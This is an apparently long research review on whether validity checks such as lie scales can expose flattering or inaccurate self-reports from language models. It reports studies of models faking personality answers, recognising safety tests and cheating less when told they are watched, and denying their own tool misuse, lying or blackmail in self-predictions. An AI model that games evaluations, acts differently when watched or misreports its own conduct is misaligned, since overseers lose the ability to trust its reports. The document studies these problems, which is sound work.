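The percentage-point change in the trait score is a better guide than the index to how far a profile has moved, because the index can be near −1 or +1 even when few answers change. If ten answers out of 1,000 change and all become milder, the index is −0.91, but the trait score falls by only one percentage point. If 300 become milder and 200 darker, the index is −0.20 and the score falls by ten points.

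The models responded less consistently to the settings that favoured a dark profile, perhaps because the prompts were ambiguous or because training had made the models reluctant to describe themselves as callous. A follow-up experiment used explicit instructions to project a ruthless profile for the job or to simulate severe impairment for the court. In the job setting, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models, so they could clearly produce dark profiles when the request was plain. GPT-4.1 gave some of the strongest responses, but between 37 and 61 per cent of its answers were missing or filtered, mostly in the court setting, so its scores describe only the questions it answered.

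Like Salecha and colleagues' one-question scores, the baseline scores can't be taken as the true ones. A promise of privacy is also a cue, and a model might respond to it by writing what a person would confess in private. The baseline prompt was also much shorter than the others, and the baseline and each setting had only one wording. The direction of the shifts is still informative, because a longer prompt alone would not explain why the treatment centre lowered the scores and the cost-cutting job raised them.

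That contrast also suggests a weakness in matched pairs. Okada and colleagues matched statements on how desirable they are in an adult generally, but a particular audience may want something more specific. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" are equally desirable on that scale, though an employer about to dismiss half a department might well prefer the second. A model that inferred this preference could still fake its answer.

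### Models that recognise a test

The models Popa and her co-authors tested picked up the incentive from a description of the setting, but newer models often suspect a test without one. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models recognise safety tests and adjust their responses. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on the laboratory's measure of this awareness.

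A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic examined the internal states of its models during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that the company gives little idea of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

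*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told that their behaviour is being measured. The task was designed to tempt models into cheating, and in some runs the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws and whose prompt did not mention a test of conduct. The results come from a couple of days' work and peralice calls them tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

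Recognising an evaluation doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, however. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Stating the correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and stating an incorrect one shifted it in the opposite direction.

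This may help to explain the questionnaire results. Salecha and colleagues' label named a Big Five personality survey, which reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence, and peralice's line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. Personality items usually reveal their purpose even without a label, since Song and colleagues' models could often name the trait that a standard item measured. Removing only words like "test" and "assessment" from the prompt therefore probably leaves the cue that matters. However, the recent evidence concerns agents carrying out tasks, so its figures for cheating don't measure agreeableness.

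Better recognition could also make the older experiments misleading to repeat. They need a condition in which the model doesn't realise what the questions are for. If a current model can identify a personality test from a single item, it may give approved answers from the first question, and its scores will barely change between one question and 20. It would then seem that being tested no longer affected the model's answers, when in fact the model had recognised the test both times. Observing what a model does in ordinary use would avoid the problem, but that may be getting harder too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

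### Whether a lie scale would have followed the shifts

Salecha, O'Malley, Okada, Popa and their co-authors all changed the conditions and saw the scores change, but none also gave the models a lie scale. No published experiment seems to have given a model a reason to look good and checked whether its lie score rose along with its trait scores.

The closest results come from studies with other aims. Speed compared GPT-3.5 with the less guarded Samson, but these two systems behave differently, so the comparison doesn't show how one system responds to different incentives. The role experiment used only GPT-3.5 and showed that lie scores can change a lot. It is not yet known whether they change more when a model exaggerates than when it truthfully describes someone good.

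If a researcher added a lie scale to Okada and colleagues' experiment, the score would very probably rise under the instruction to impress. That instruction raised ratings on every trait in every model, and it would likely also elicit claims to the uncommon virtues listed in a lie scale. The rise alone would be a weak result, for the same reason it is weak in people who fake on request.

The personas allow a harder test because the researcher knows what each one is supposed to be like. Some could be written as kind, with enough detail to determine the truthful answers to the lie items too. The invented figures below show the results a useful scale would give.

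| Persona and instruction | Agreeableness score | Virtues claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Average, told to be honest | 14 | 4 |
| Kind, told to be honest | 18 | 5 |
| Average, told to impress | 18 | 7 |

Real and faked kindness both raise the agreeableness score by four points, but real kindness adds one virtue to the lie score and faked kindness adds three. These figures would give the two unknowns in the earlier algebra, with *a* = 0.25 for real change and *k* = 0.75 for exaggeration. If the kind persona also claimed seven virtues, the lie scale could not distinguish real kindness from faked kindness, however reliably its score rose when the model was told to impress.

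Estimates from personas would measure the effect of role-play, and post-training might raise lie scores by a different amount. The estimates could also depend on the audience. A model applying for Popa and colleagues' cost-cutting job would have reason to claim fewer saintly virtues, so its scores on a scale like L or the Marlowe-Crowne might fall just when it was tailoring its answers most. The Bidimensional Index, which has separate items for boasts about competence and goodness, would have a better chance of detecting this tailoring.

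## Whether removing flattering answers makes models' self-reports accurate

Studies that compare models' self-reports with their behaviour suggest that flattering answers explain only part of the error. Even a lie scale that measured exaggeration perfectly could be of little use if models' answers would be wrong without the exaggeration. A psychologist can hope that an applicant who stops boasting will describe himself more or less correctly, because he has known himself for years, but nobody can assume this of a language model.

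### Trait scores and behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion* gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, then tested them on tasks psychologists use with people. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some would lose it points. In a sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma, then received it again with a user's contrary opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyped word associations, whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy on factual questions, and whether it gave the same confidence when it reconsidered the question.

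The researchers used human studies to predict the direction of each link between a trait and a task, for instance that more agreeable respondents would give way more often. About 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the predicted direction, where guessing would give 50. About one link in eight was therefore both significant and in the predicted direction. Chance alone would make about one in 20 significant, which suggests that the scores had some connection with behaviour, but they are not much help in predicting it if the direction of a link can't be known in advance.

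The design could have missed some accurate self-reports. It correlated scores with behaviour across repeated runs of each model, and post-training makes a model's scores vary less between runs. A model that always rated itself as kind and always behaved kindly would show no correlation.

A second experiment avoided this problem by changing the scores deliberately. The researchers prompted models to adopt an agreeable persona, then tested whether they could detect it from a model's results. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was in use by about 52. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, and by no more than about 1.4 under any of three versions of the prompt. A self-regulation persona likewise changed the questionnaire scores but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card game.

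This is what an artifact of optimization would look like, except that a prompt produced it instead of training. However, sycophancy is a debatable criterion for agreeableness, since a kind person may hold firm on a moral question. In the 2023 experiment with trait adjectives, the prompts changed the models' social media posts as well as their test answers. Personas may affect a model's writing more than its decisions.

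Asking a model what to do in a particular situation comes closer to testing its behaviour than asking it to rate itself. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, which introduced the TRAIT benchmark. They used GPT-4 to expand 71 items from two human inventories into 1,600 descriptions and placed each description in five everyday situations. For example, an item about being outgoing became a question from someone who walks to clear their head and wonders about inviting friends. Each question has four options, two typical of people high on the trait and two of people low on it.

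The format reduced some practical problems. Eight models refused 54 per cent of the items on a standard Big Five inventory when they could answer in their own words, but only 3 per cent of the TRAIT questions. Changing the order of the options also affected their TRAIT answers much less than their self-ratings, although rewording a question changed both about equally often.

Instruction tuning raised one Llama 2 model's agreeableness by 22.9 percentage points on TRAIT, which scores a model's decisions among four options. The agreeable profile therefore isn't confined to self-ratings, although Lee and colleagues state that models' self-ratings differ from their decisions. It may still appear only on tests, because a model can identify the kinder of four options about as easily as it can identify a flattering item.

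The choices also varied with the situation. When the same description of agreeableness appeared in five situations, the models split their answers three to two in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 62.5 per cent expected from five coin tosses. Even an accurate agreeableness score would therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about any one choice.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tied its scenarios more closely to the self-ratings. Models rated statements of preference, and the researchers measured how strongly the models' choices in scenarios derived from each statement supported it. The ratings and choices were weakly related. Within individual models the relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits higher self-ratings generally went with less supportive choices.

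Asking chatbots about human traits doesn't seem to be the only reason their self-reports are inaccurate. Self-reports on Contreras's items about what chatbots do correlated only .09 on average with human ratings of behaviour. The result for guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, is the most informative because the human ratings were more reliable for it than for any other scale. Those ratings correlated −.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

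The results also depended on who rated the models. On responsiveness, a broad "good assistant" scale, self-reports correlated .53 with ratings by other language models and .18 with ratings by people. The difference was only just significant, but a researcher who relied on model judges would have thought these self-reports fairly accurate.

Flattery alone can't easily explain such low correlations, because inflating every model's scores by the same amount would leave the correlation between self-report and behaviour unchanged. Either flattery inflates some models' scores far more than others', or the answers would contain little information about the particular model even without flattery.

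### Predicting conduct one situation at a time

Blandfort and Pawar tested the second possibility. They measured the behaviour of nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations. Some were exam-based and tested, for example, whether a model would give up a correct answer under pushback or choose a wrong answer that earned more points. In others the model acted as an agent, for instance as an airline assistant whose customer keeps demanding something that company policy forbids. The rest covered demographic bias, exam accuracy, handing customers over to a human, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, and scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets.

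Each evaluation had several conditions, such as different exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each. They asked the model to predict those rates and correlated its predictions with the measurements. Understating every rate by the same amount doesn't lower this correlation either, but a model that predicted zero for every condition scored zero.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
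|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | .16 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | .24 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

Showing a model the exact items made its answers better predictors of behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' item-based answers correlated .27 with their own behaviour and .25 with the behaviour of the other models. In a separate check on six models, the models predicted behaviour as well from another model's record of past behaviour as from their own.

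These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be no individual differences for self-reports to capture. The models were nearly alike in exam accuracy, where only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. On the airline policy test, about 97 per cent was specific to a model, and self-reports failed there too.

The estimates are rough because some evaluations had as few as seven conditions. The larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed no detectable advantage in describing themselves, but the study couldn't rule out a modest one.

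### Making admissions easier

Because a model might know how it behaves and avoid saying so, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed methods that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. In a list experiment, respondents say how many behaviours on a list apply to them but not which ones, so nobody has to admit to a particular behaviour. Half of the lists include the sensitive behaviour. If the average count is 1.4 without it and 1.7 with it, the implied rate of that behaviour is 30 per cent.

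The list experiment covered six models and four evaluations, with 100 runs for each question. Its predictions had an average correlation of .00 with behaviour. Promising anonymity didn't help either. The randomized response technique, in which chance determines some of the answers, worked for only one model on one evaluation, and only because that model chose the evasive option more often in some conditions than in others.

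Wording made more difference, at least for one model. Llama 4 Maverick denied that it would ever misuse a tool until the researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time. Its predictions then correlated .47 with its behaviour, and the researchers replicated the result. Other models responded to the same wording with flat denials or noise.

One Gemini model predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer 75 per cent of the time on average. Its prediction dropped to zero when the prompt made the question sound worse by explaining that the test counted wrong answers chosen for points.

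Blandfort and Pawar conclude from such results that suppression is "real but local". Some models hold back admissions on some subjects, but a technique that draws more admissions from one model fails on another. Removing the suppression also doesn't restore accurate self-knowledge in general.

The failed list experiment is weaker evidence than it would be in people, because the method works by protecting respondents who fear exposure. A model that has learned to deny misconduct in any wording may have no such fear. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. Asking about AI agents in general is a better test, because a model can predict bad behaviour without attributing it to itself. Models answered that question less evasively, but their answers still described AI assistants in general.

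### Flattering answers and generic answers

The same pair of questions shows how much of the error comes from flattery. The table gives the average gap between predicted and measured rates on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, when the models had only a description of the situation. Rates run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the models predicted less bad behaviour than they showed.

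| Behaviour | Error when asked about itself | Error when asked about AI agents in general | Shift from naming the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing tools under pressure | −.42 | −.35 | −.06 |
| Lying under pressure | −.34 | −.19 | −.14 |
| Blackmail, leaks and similar acts | −.33 | −.17 | −.17 |
| Breaking airline policy | −.12 | −.05 | −.06 |
| Giving up correct answers | −.08 | +.05 | −.13 |
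| Choosing wrong answers for points | −.02 | +.31 | −.32 |

(The last column can differ by .01 from the other two because of rounding.)

The models flattered themselves on all six, but this explains very little of their error on tool misuse, which came mostly from underestimating how often any AI agent would do it. In the last row, the flattering answer was almost exactly right on average and the generic one was far too high, so correcting for flattery would have made the prediction worse. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it describes their data and doesn't confirm a prediction.

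Even where flattery causes the error in the average, removing it may not help anyone compare models. Suppose three hypothetical models all estimate that AI assistants give way to users 30 per cent of the time, but each reports 5 per cent for itself. A perfect lie scale would detect the 25-point shift and add it back, giving all three the same score of 30 per cent.

| Model | Actual rate | Self-report | Self-report after correction |
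|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Birch | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Cedar | 50% | 5% | 30% |

The correction makes the average accurate, but it doesn't help a buyer find the model least likely to give way. It also makes Alder's report less accurate, because that report was only five points off before.

A lie scale is designed to detect flattering answers, so it can miss a self-report that is wrong because it is generic. A model that admits to the typical faults of AI assistants would get a low lie score and seem candid, whether or not it had those faults.

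Post-training may also change a model's personality scores without any self-praise, by leading it to give generic answers. It teaches the model to answer as an AI assistant, and much text describes assistants as patient and helpful. The model's agreeableness score could rise because it now applies that description to itself, even if its behavior stays the same.

Generic descriptions can still be true. If post-training makes most assistants patient, a model that calls itself patient will usually be right. But the description doesn't show how this model differs from others, or whether a particular round of training changed it.

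### When self-reports do match behaviour

Some models can describe themselves accurately under the right conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that Big Five traits were too broad to predict particular acts, as they often are in people. They asked 11 models about specific behaviour, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in the card game. They based the questions on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions predict their actions, and that those intentions depend on attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control.

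| Task | Correlation within one conversation | Correlation across separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was .40, similar to the correlation between people's stated intentions and their behaviour. Big Five scores never got above .07 on those tasks, so part of the earlier failure came from asking the models the wrong questions.

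But if a model answers the questionnaire first in the same conversation, its answers are still in its context when it does the task. The sycophancy result disappeared when the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in both settings, but their sycophantic behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other, apparently because answering the questions had changed how they acted afterwards. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour overall, and detailed personas didn't restore it in the other models.

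The honesty result is harder to dismiss because most of it remained after the separation. The implicit bias result also remained, but in the opposite direction, with stronger stated intentions to avoid bias going with more stereotyped answers. A lie scale needs claims of virtue to be a sign of worse conduct, as they were for implicit bias, but for honesty they were a sign of better conduct. A general lie scale that added both kinds of claim together could lose the information in each.

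Training experiments provide further counter-evidence. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned. Some of the models trained on obvious lies also admitted to giving false information, which a generic description of AI assistants wouldn't include.

Blandfort and Pawar trained the four models on records of how much each model's answers about its behaviour depended on whether "yes" or "no" was the affirmative option. The training also made the models somewhat better at predicting this tendency in themselves. On question categories left out of the training, the correlation between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's predictions of the tendency and its actual behaviour rose from −.17 to .72.

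In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict features of their next response, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. Its descriptions of how it behaves across situations barely improved, with the average correlation moving from .18 to .19, so predicting a single response seems to be a different skill from describing general behaviour.

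The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. A model trained on lies has a large difference from the typical assistant that it can report, but standard training does little to teach a model how it differs in subtler ways from other commercial models. The generic explanation is therefore stronger for the released models that people usually test than for models trained to have an obvious habit. It describes how current models tend to answer, and could stop being true with better training.

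### Testing a desirability score against the gap

None of these studies gave models a lie scale and tested whether the score predicted the gap between self-report and behaviour. Okada and colleagues reduced flattering answers by using matched pairs, but they compared the answers with assigned personas and did not measure behaviour.

The closest test comes from Blandfort and Pawar. For each condition, they subtracted a model's prediction for AI agents in general from its prediction for itself, which gives a rough measure of self-flattery. They then correlated this difference with how the model actually differed from other models. Across four versions of the comparison, the correlations ranged from −.03 to .05, and none was distinguishable from zero. This doesn't settle the question for lie scales, which measure self-flattery with separate items about uncommon virtues rather than with the predictions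 themselves.

A direct test would need some care. The obvious approach is to subtract conduct from the trait score and correlate the result with the lie score. With all three measures standardised, the correlation is:

r(lie score, gap) = [r(TL) − r(LB)] / √[2 − 2 × r(TB)]

As before, T is the trait score, L the lie score and B the behaviour. Suppose that r(TL) is .40 because yea-saying raises both questionnaire scores, that r(LB) is zero, and that r(TB) is .09, as in Contreras's study. The lie score is then unrelated to behaviour but still correlates .30 with the gap, only because the trait score is part of the gap.

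A better test is whether the lie score and trait score together predict a model's behavior better than the trait score alone, or whether the lie score identifies models whose trait scores predict behavior poorly. Both tests would need many models. With 25 models, a simple correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant, and detecting a difference between two groups would take far more models.

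## Validity checks designed for language models

The most developed validity check for language models measures confidence rather than claims of virtue. A model answers a question and then decides whether to stand by its answer, and the researcher counts how often it stands by a wrong one. The researcher identifies wrong answers with an answer key, so nobody has to judge whether the model's claims are too good to be true.

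Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, published the check in April 2026. A corrected version in November withdrew the original's most striking results.

### Indices borrowed from the MMPI

Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions on subjects such as attention, learning and social reasoning. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. Suppose an invented model, Juniper, answers 400 such questions.

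| | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 342 | 36 |
| Withdrawn | 18 | 4 |
| Total | 360 | 40 |

Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, turns such counts into probabilities and names them after MMPI scales.

| Index | Definition | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| L | probability of keeping an answer that is wrong | 36/40 = 0.90 |
| Fp | probability of withdrawing an answer that is correct | 18/360 = 0.05 |
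| RBS | Fp minus the probability of withdrawing a wrong answer | 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 |
| TRIN | share of the more common response, keep or withdraw | 378/400 = 0.945 |
| K | probability of betting on an answer that is wrong | needs the bets |
| F | probability of withdrawing an answer on questions where at least 85 per cent of models keep theirs | needs other models |

A model with an L near 1 resembles a respondent who claims every virtue on a lie scale, since it keeps its answers even when they are wrong. A model with a high Fp resembles a respondent who exaggerates illness, because it withdraws answers that were correct. If RBS is above zero, the model is more likely to withdraw correct answers than wrong ones, so its confidence is inversely related to its accuracy. TRIN is only a warning, because an accurate model should keep most of its answers.

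The November rules classify a model as Invalid if L is at least 0.95, Fp is at least 0.50 or RBS is above zero, and the excess is too large to be due to chance. A model is Valid only if RBS is reliably below zero. Most remaining cases, including Juniper, are Indeterminate. Juniper withdrew errors twice as often as correct answers, but that figure is based on only four errors, and the plausible range for its RBS is −0.18 to +0.02.

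Cacioli argues that this check doesn't require guessing why a model answered as it did, whereas a psychologist reading an ordinary lie scale usually has to guess why the respondent claimed so much. Signal detection theory began with human observers, but its formulas measure the sensitivity of any detector, and keep-or-withdraw decisions can likewise be analysed whatever makes them. If a model keeps 95 per cent of its errors, its decisions don't help to find those errors, whether it is boasting, imitating confident text or doing something that psychological terms don't describe.

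That argument is sound for confidence. It also means that an Invalid result shows only that a signal is useless, not that the model was trying to look good.

### The first results and what went wrong

In April, Cacioli judged four of 20 models invalid: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking and Gemma 3 1B. The correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being correct averaged .18 in the other 16 models and −.20 in these four, which suggested that the four tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones.

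The invalid group's average correlation is misleading because it is roughly zero without DeepSeek-R1. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a correlation of −.80 for that model and .00, .05 and −.03 for the other three.

DeepSeek-R1's figure turned out to come from a software error. One part of the test asked for free-text answers to 72 questions, and the model declined 71 of them. The software recorded each decline as "keep" and "bet" by default, and the grader marked it wrong. The model therefore appeared to bet on its mistakes when it had mostly not answered. The grader also matched text too literally. About half of the 168 errors it recorded in that part, across all models, were correct answers, such as (1 + √5)/2 where the key had "golden ratio".

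The November version omits that part and uses the remaining 452 questions, each with two options. It classifies 15 models as Valid, four as Indeterminate and one as Invalid.

| Model | Errors | L | Fp | Correlation with correctness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | too few errors | .95 | .03 | Invalid: withdraws nearly everything |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | .96 | .04 | .00 | Indeterminate: keeps nearly every error |
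| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 27 | .96 | .01 | .08 | Indeterminate: keeps nearly every error |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | .91 | .03 | .08 | Indeterminate: no detectable link |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | .52 | .38 | .08 | Indeterminate: no detectable link |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking are above the limit for L but made too few errors to confirm it. A model that keeps every error must make at least 35 errors to be rated Invalid, and one that keeps 95 per cent of them must make at least 139. Ten of the 20 models made fewer than 35. It is therefore harder to show that a model's confidence is uninformative when the model is more accurate, because it makes fewer errors.

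The new version omits the comparison of .18 with −.20. A model now counts as Valid only if it shows a reliable link between confidence and correctness, so the two groups would differ by definition.

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, corrects a similar mistake in a study of 33 models. When the software could not find a model's stated confidence, it filled in 50, and it did so for 980 of one model's 1,500 answers. The same error could occur when a chatbot takes a lie scale. Models refuse many personality items, and a program that stored refusals as "false" would add a point to the L scale for each L-scale item refused.

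### How far the check can be trusted

The April work also tested the check on eight simulated answering rules, such as always withdrawing, and reported that it classified all eight correctly. But a rule that keeps 80 per cent of answers at random, whether right or wrong, passed about half the time. Its L of 0.80 and Fp of 0.20 are both within the limits. Its RBS averages 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, so by chance it falls slightly below zero, and the rule passes, in about half of all samples. The first version in effect included the MMPI's check for fixed answers but not its check for random ones. When RBS must be reliably below zero, the random rule passes in only 2 or 3 per cent of simulations.

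Cacioli had also used L to explain how much more often a model withdraws errors than correct answers. By the definitions above,

difference in withdrawal = (1 − L) − Fp

Adding L to accuracy as a predictor raised the share of variance explained from 3 to 36 per cent, but some of that increase was guaranteed because L is part of the quantity being predicted. When Cacioli instead predicted the correlation between keeping and correctness, adding L raised the share from 7 to 24 per cent, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

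The companion study of criterion validity has a related problem. It tested whether a model's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its errors, using the probability that a random correct answer receives more confidence than a random error (0.5 would be guessing). Valid models averaged .624 and Invalid ones .357. But the study computed this measure largely from the same keep-or-withdraw decisions that had produced the verdicts, and Cacioli now calls the comparison "close to circular". Cacioli also concedes in the November version that the check is no more sensitive than a plain significance test on the correlation. However, the check also shows why a model failed, which matters because a model that withdraws everything needs a different remedy from one that keeps everything.

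The verdicts are still provisional. Cacioli kept the limits from the first version, describing them as logical boundaries, but set most of the other rules using the same 20 models that the check then judged. When Cacioli repeatedly drew a random half of the questions, only six of the 20 models got their original verdict at least 90% of the time. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), which describes the questions, cautions that keep-or-withdraw decisions may measure response style as much as self-monitoring.

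No other research group seems to have replicated the check. The closest attempt is a preregistered study by the same author, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), in which seven small models answered 524 trivia questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. All seven were classed as Invalid. They reported at least 95 per cent confidence in about 92 per cent of their answers, so their ratings clearly gave no useful warning signal. But the study counted any rating of 50 or above as high confidence, a threshold at which most models fail. Of the 33 models in the atlas, 24 were Invalid at that threshold, but 28 were Valid when it was raised to 90.

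The format of the question matters as much as the cutoff. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking all passed when they stated their confidence as a number and the cutoff was 90. Three Gemma 3 models did the opposite, passing when they decided whether to keep or withdraw an answer and failing when they gave a number. Across the 20 models, Cacioli found essentially no correlation (−.07) between the two formats in how well confidence tracked correctness.

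This is discouraging for lie scales, which use answers to one set of items to judge answers to another. If a judgment about a model's confidence doesn't hold when the format changes, it isn't safe to assume that a judgment about its claims of virtue applies to its agreeableness ratings.

### Why traits are harder than confidence

Cacioli's indices work because every answer is right or wrong, but a personality item such as "I am considerate" has no correct answer. One way to check such an item is to compare what a model claims with what it does. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' claims about their altruism with their behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, the models' self-reports averaged 77.5 and their behaviour 65.6. Eighteen models claimed at least five points more than they showed. Grok 4 Fast claimed 89 per cent and acted altruistically 56 per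 cent of the time.

The size of that gap depends on treating a questionnaire average and a rate of altruistic choices as the same unit, so it may not accurately measure false self-praise. A model's fairly strong agreement with altruistic statements isn't a prediction that it will be altruistic in exactly 77.5 per cent of decisions. The ranking of models is more reliable than the gap, but it still depends on the two scales corresponding in the same way for every model.

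Another possible index needs no behavioural record. Plisiecki and colleagues calculated the gap between a model's admissions of distress and flaws when simulating a person and its admissions when answering as itself. Base models already admitted slightly more as the simulated person, by .09 on a scale from 0 to 1. After post-training, models with a larger gap in this direction tended to admit less about themselves (a correlation of −.86).

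A large gap doesn't necessarily indicate suppression. Part of the correlation is automatic, because the gap is calculated from the self-report, and a model that really had fewer flaws than the average person would also have a large gap. The index could help to show which role a model is answering in, but not whether the answer is true.

### A proposal for virtue claims that researchers can check

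A lie scale for models could instead ask about virtues that can be checked by counting recorded behavior. No published study appears to have built such a scale and tested it against trait scores, so this design is a proposal and its numbers are invented.

Each virtue would have a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed statement. The model would count as claiming the virtue only if it agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, so a model that agreed with everything wouldn't count as claiming any virtue.

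| Forward-keyed statement | Reverse-keyed statement | Behavioural check |
|---|---|---|
| Without web search, I never invent a citation. | Without web search, some sources I cite don't exist. | Look up every reference in 300 answers |
| I never drop a correct answer just because a user objects. | I sometimes drop a correct answer when a user objects. | Object to 300 correct answers and count the reversals |
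| I never say I have tested code that I haven't run. | I sometimes say code is tested when I haven't run it. | Compare what the model reported in 300 coding tasks with the log of commands |

For the citation item, researchers would turn web search off and ask for references on 300 narrow topics. They would decide beforehand what failure rate to tolerate, because a single invented reference in a million answers would make "never" false, but a user would learn little from that. If the limit is 1 per cent of answers, 300 answers with no invented reference are just enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit. If 12 of the 300 answers contain an invented reference, the claim is false. If only one or two do, the model would need more testing.

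Counts like these have an advantage over general impressions. In Contreras's study, human ratings of each model's behaviour were so inconsistent that even a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at most at .55 to .78, depending on the trait. The models' rankings on rating-scale statements were also unrelated to their rankings on scenario questions about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −.07), so researchers should choose a format before they collect data.

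Cacioli's definitions then carry over. L becomes the probability that a model claims a virtue its record contradicts, and Fp becomes the probability that it denies a virtue its record confirms. In this example, Juniper and Hazel, another invented model, answer items about 30 virtues.

| | Juniper | Hazel |
|---|---|---|
| Virtues the record confirms | 12 | 24 |
| Claimed among those | 11 | 23 |
| Virtues the record contradicts | 18 | 6 |
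| Claimed among those | 9 | 3 |
| All virtues claimed | 20 | 26 |
| L, the false-claim rate | 9/18 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Hazel would score as the more suspicious of the two on an ordinary lie scale, which counts true claims as well as false ones. The false-claim rate is the same for both, so Hazel is no longer penalized for behaving well. But Hazel's rate is based on only six failings, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.81. Well-behaved models would need longer scales, just as accurate models need more questions before anyone can judge their confidence.

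A score could also improve between releases for different reasons. Cacioli separates fixing confident errors from becoming less confident in the errors that remain. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83 per cent of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had got confidently wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed only 35 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's confident errors, but its average confidence on the rest fell from 89 to 81. A developer who wants to know whether a new model has become more candid should likewise look at the failings that the old and new versions share.

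Researchers can already see from the record how a model handles citations and code, so the scale would be useful only if false claims about them also indicated inflated scores for traits that nobody had measured directly. Testing whether they do requires models whose training is known.

### Comparison models with known training

In a validation study, researchers could make three copies of each of 12 different open models. They would train the first copy only to give approved answers to agreeableness items, the second only on considerate conduct, without any self-descriptions, and the third on neutral text. The first two copies would be real versions of the models in the earlier thought experiment, which gave identical answers but behaved differently.

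It is hard to change a model's answers without changing its behaviour. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions took the point of view of someone who felt, for example, incapable or capable. The training data contained no factual questions, but in the models tested on such questions, the "incapable" versions answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the "capable" ones, on questions that both could answer.

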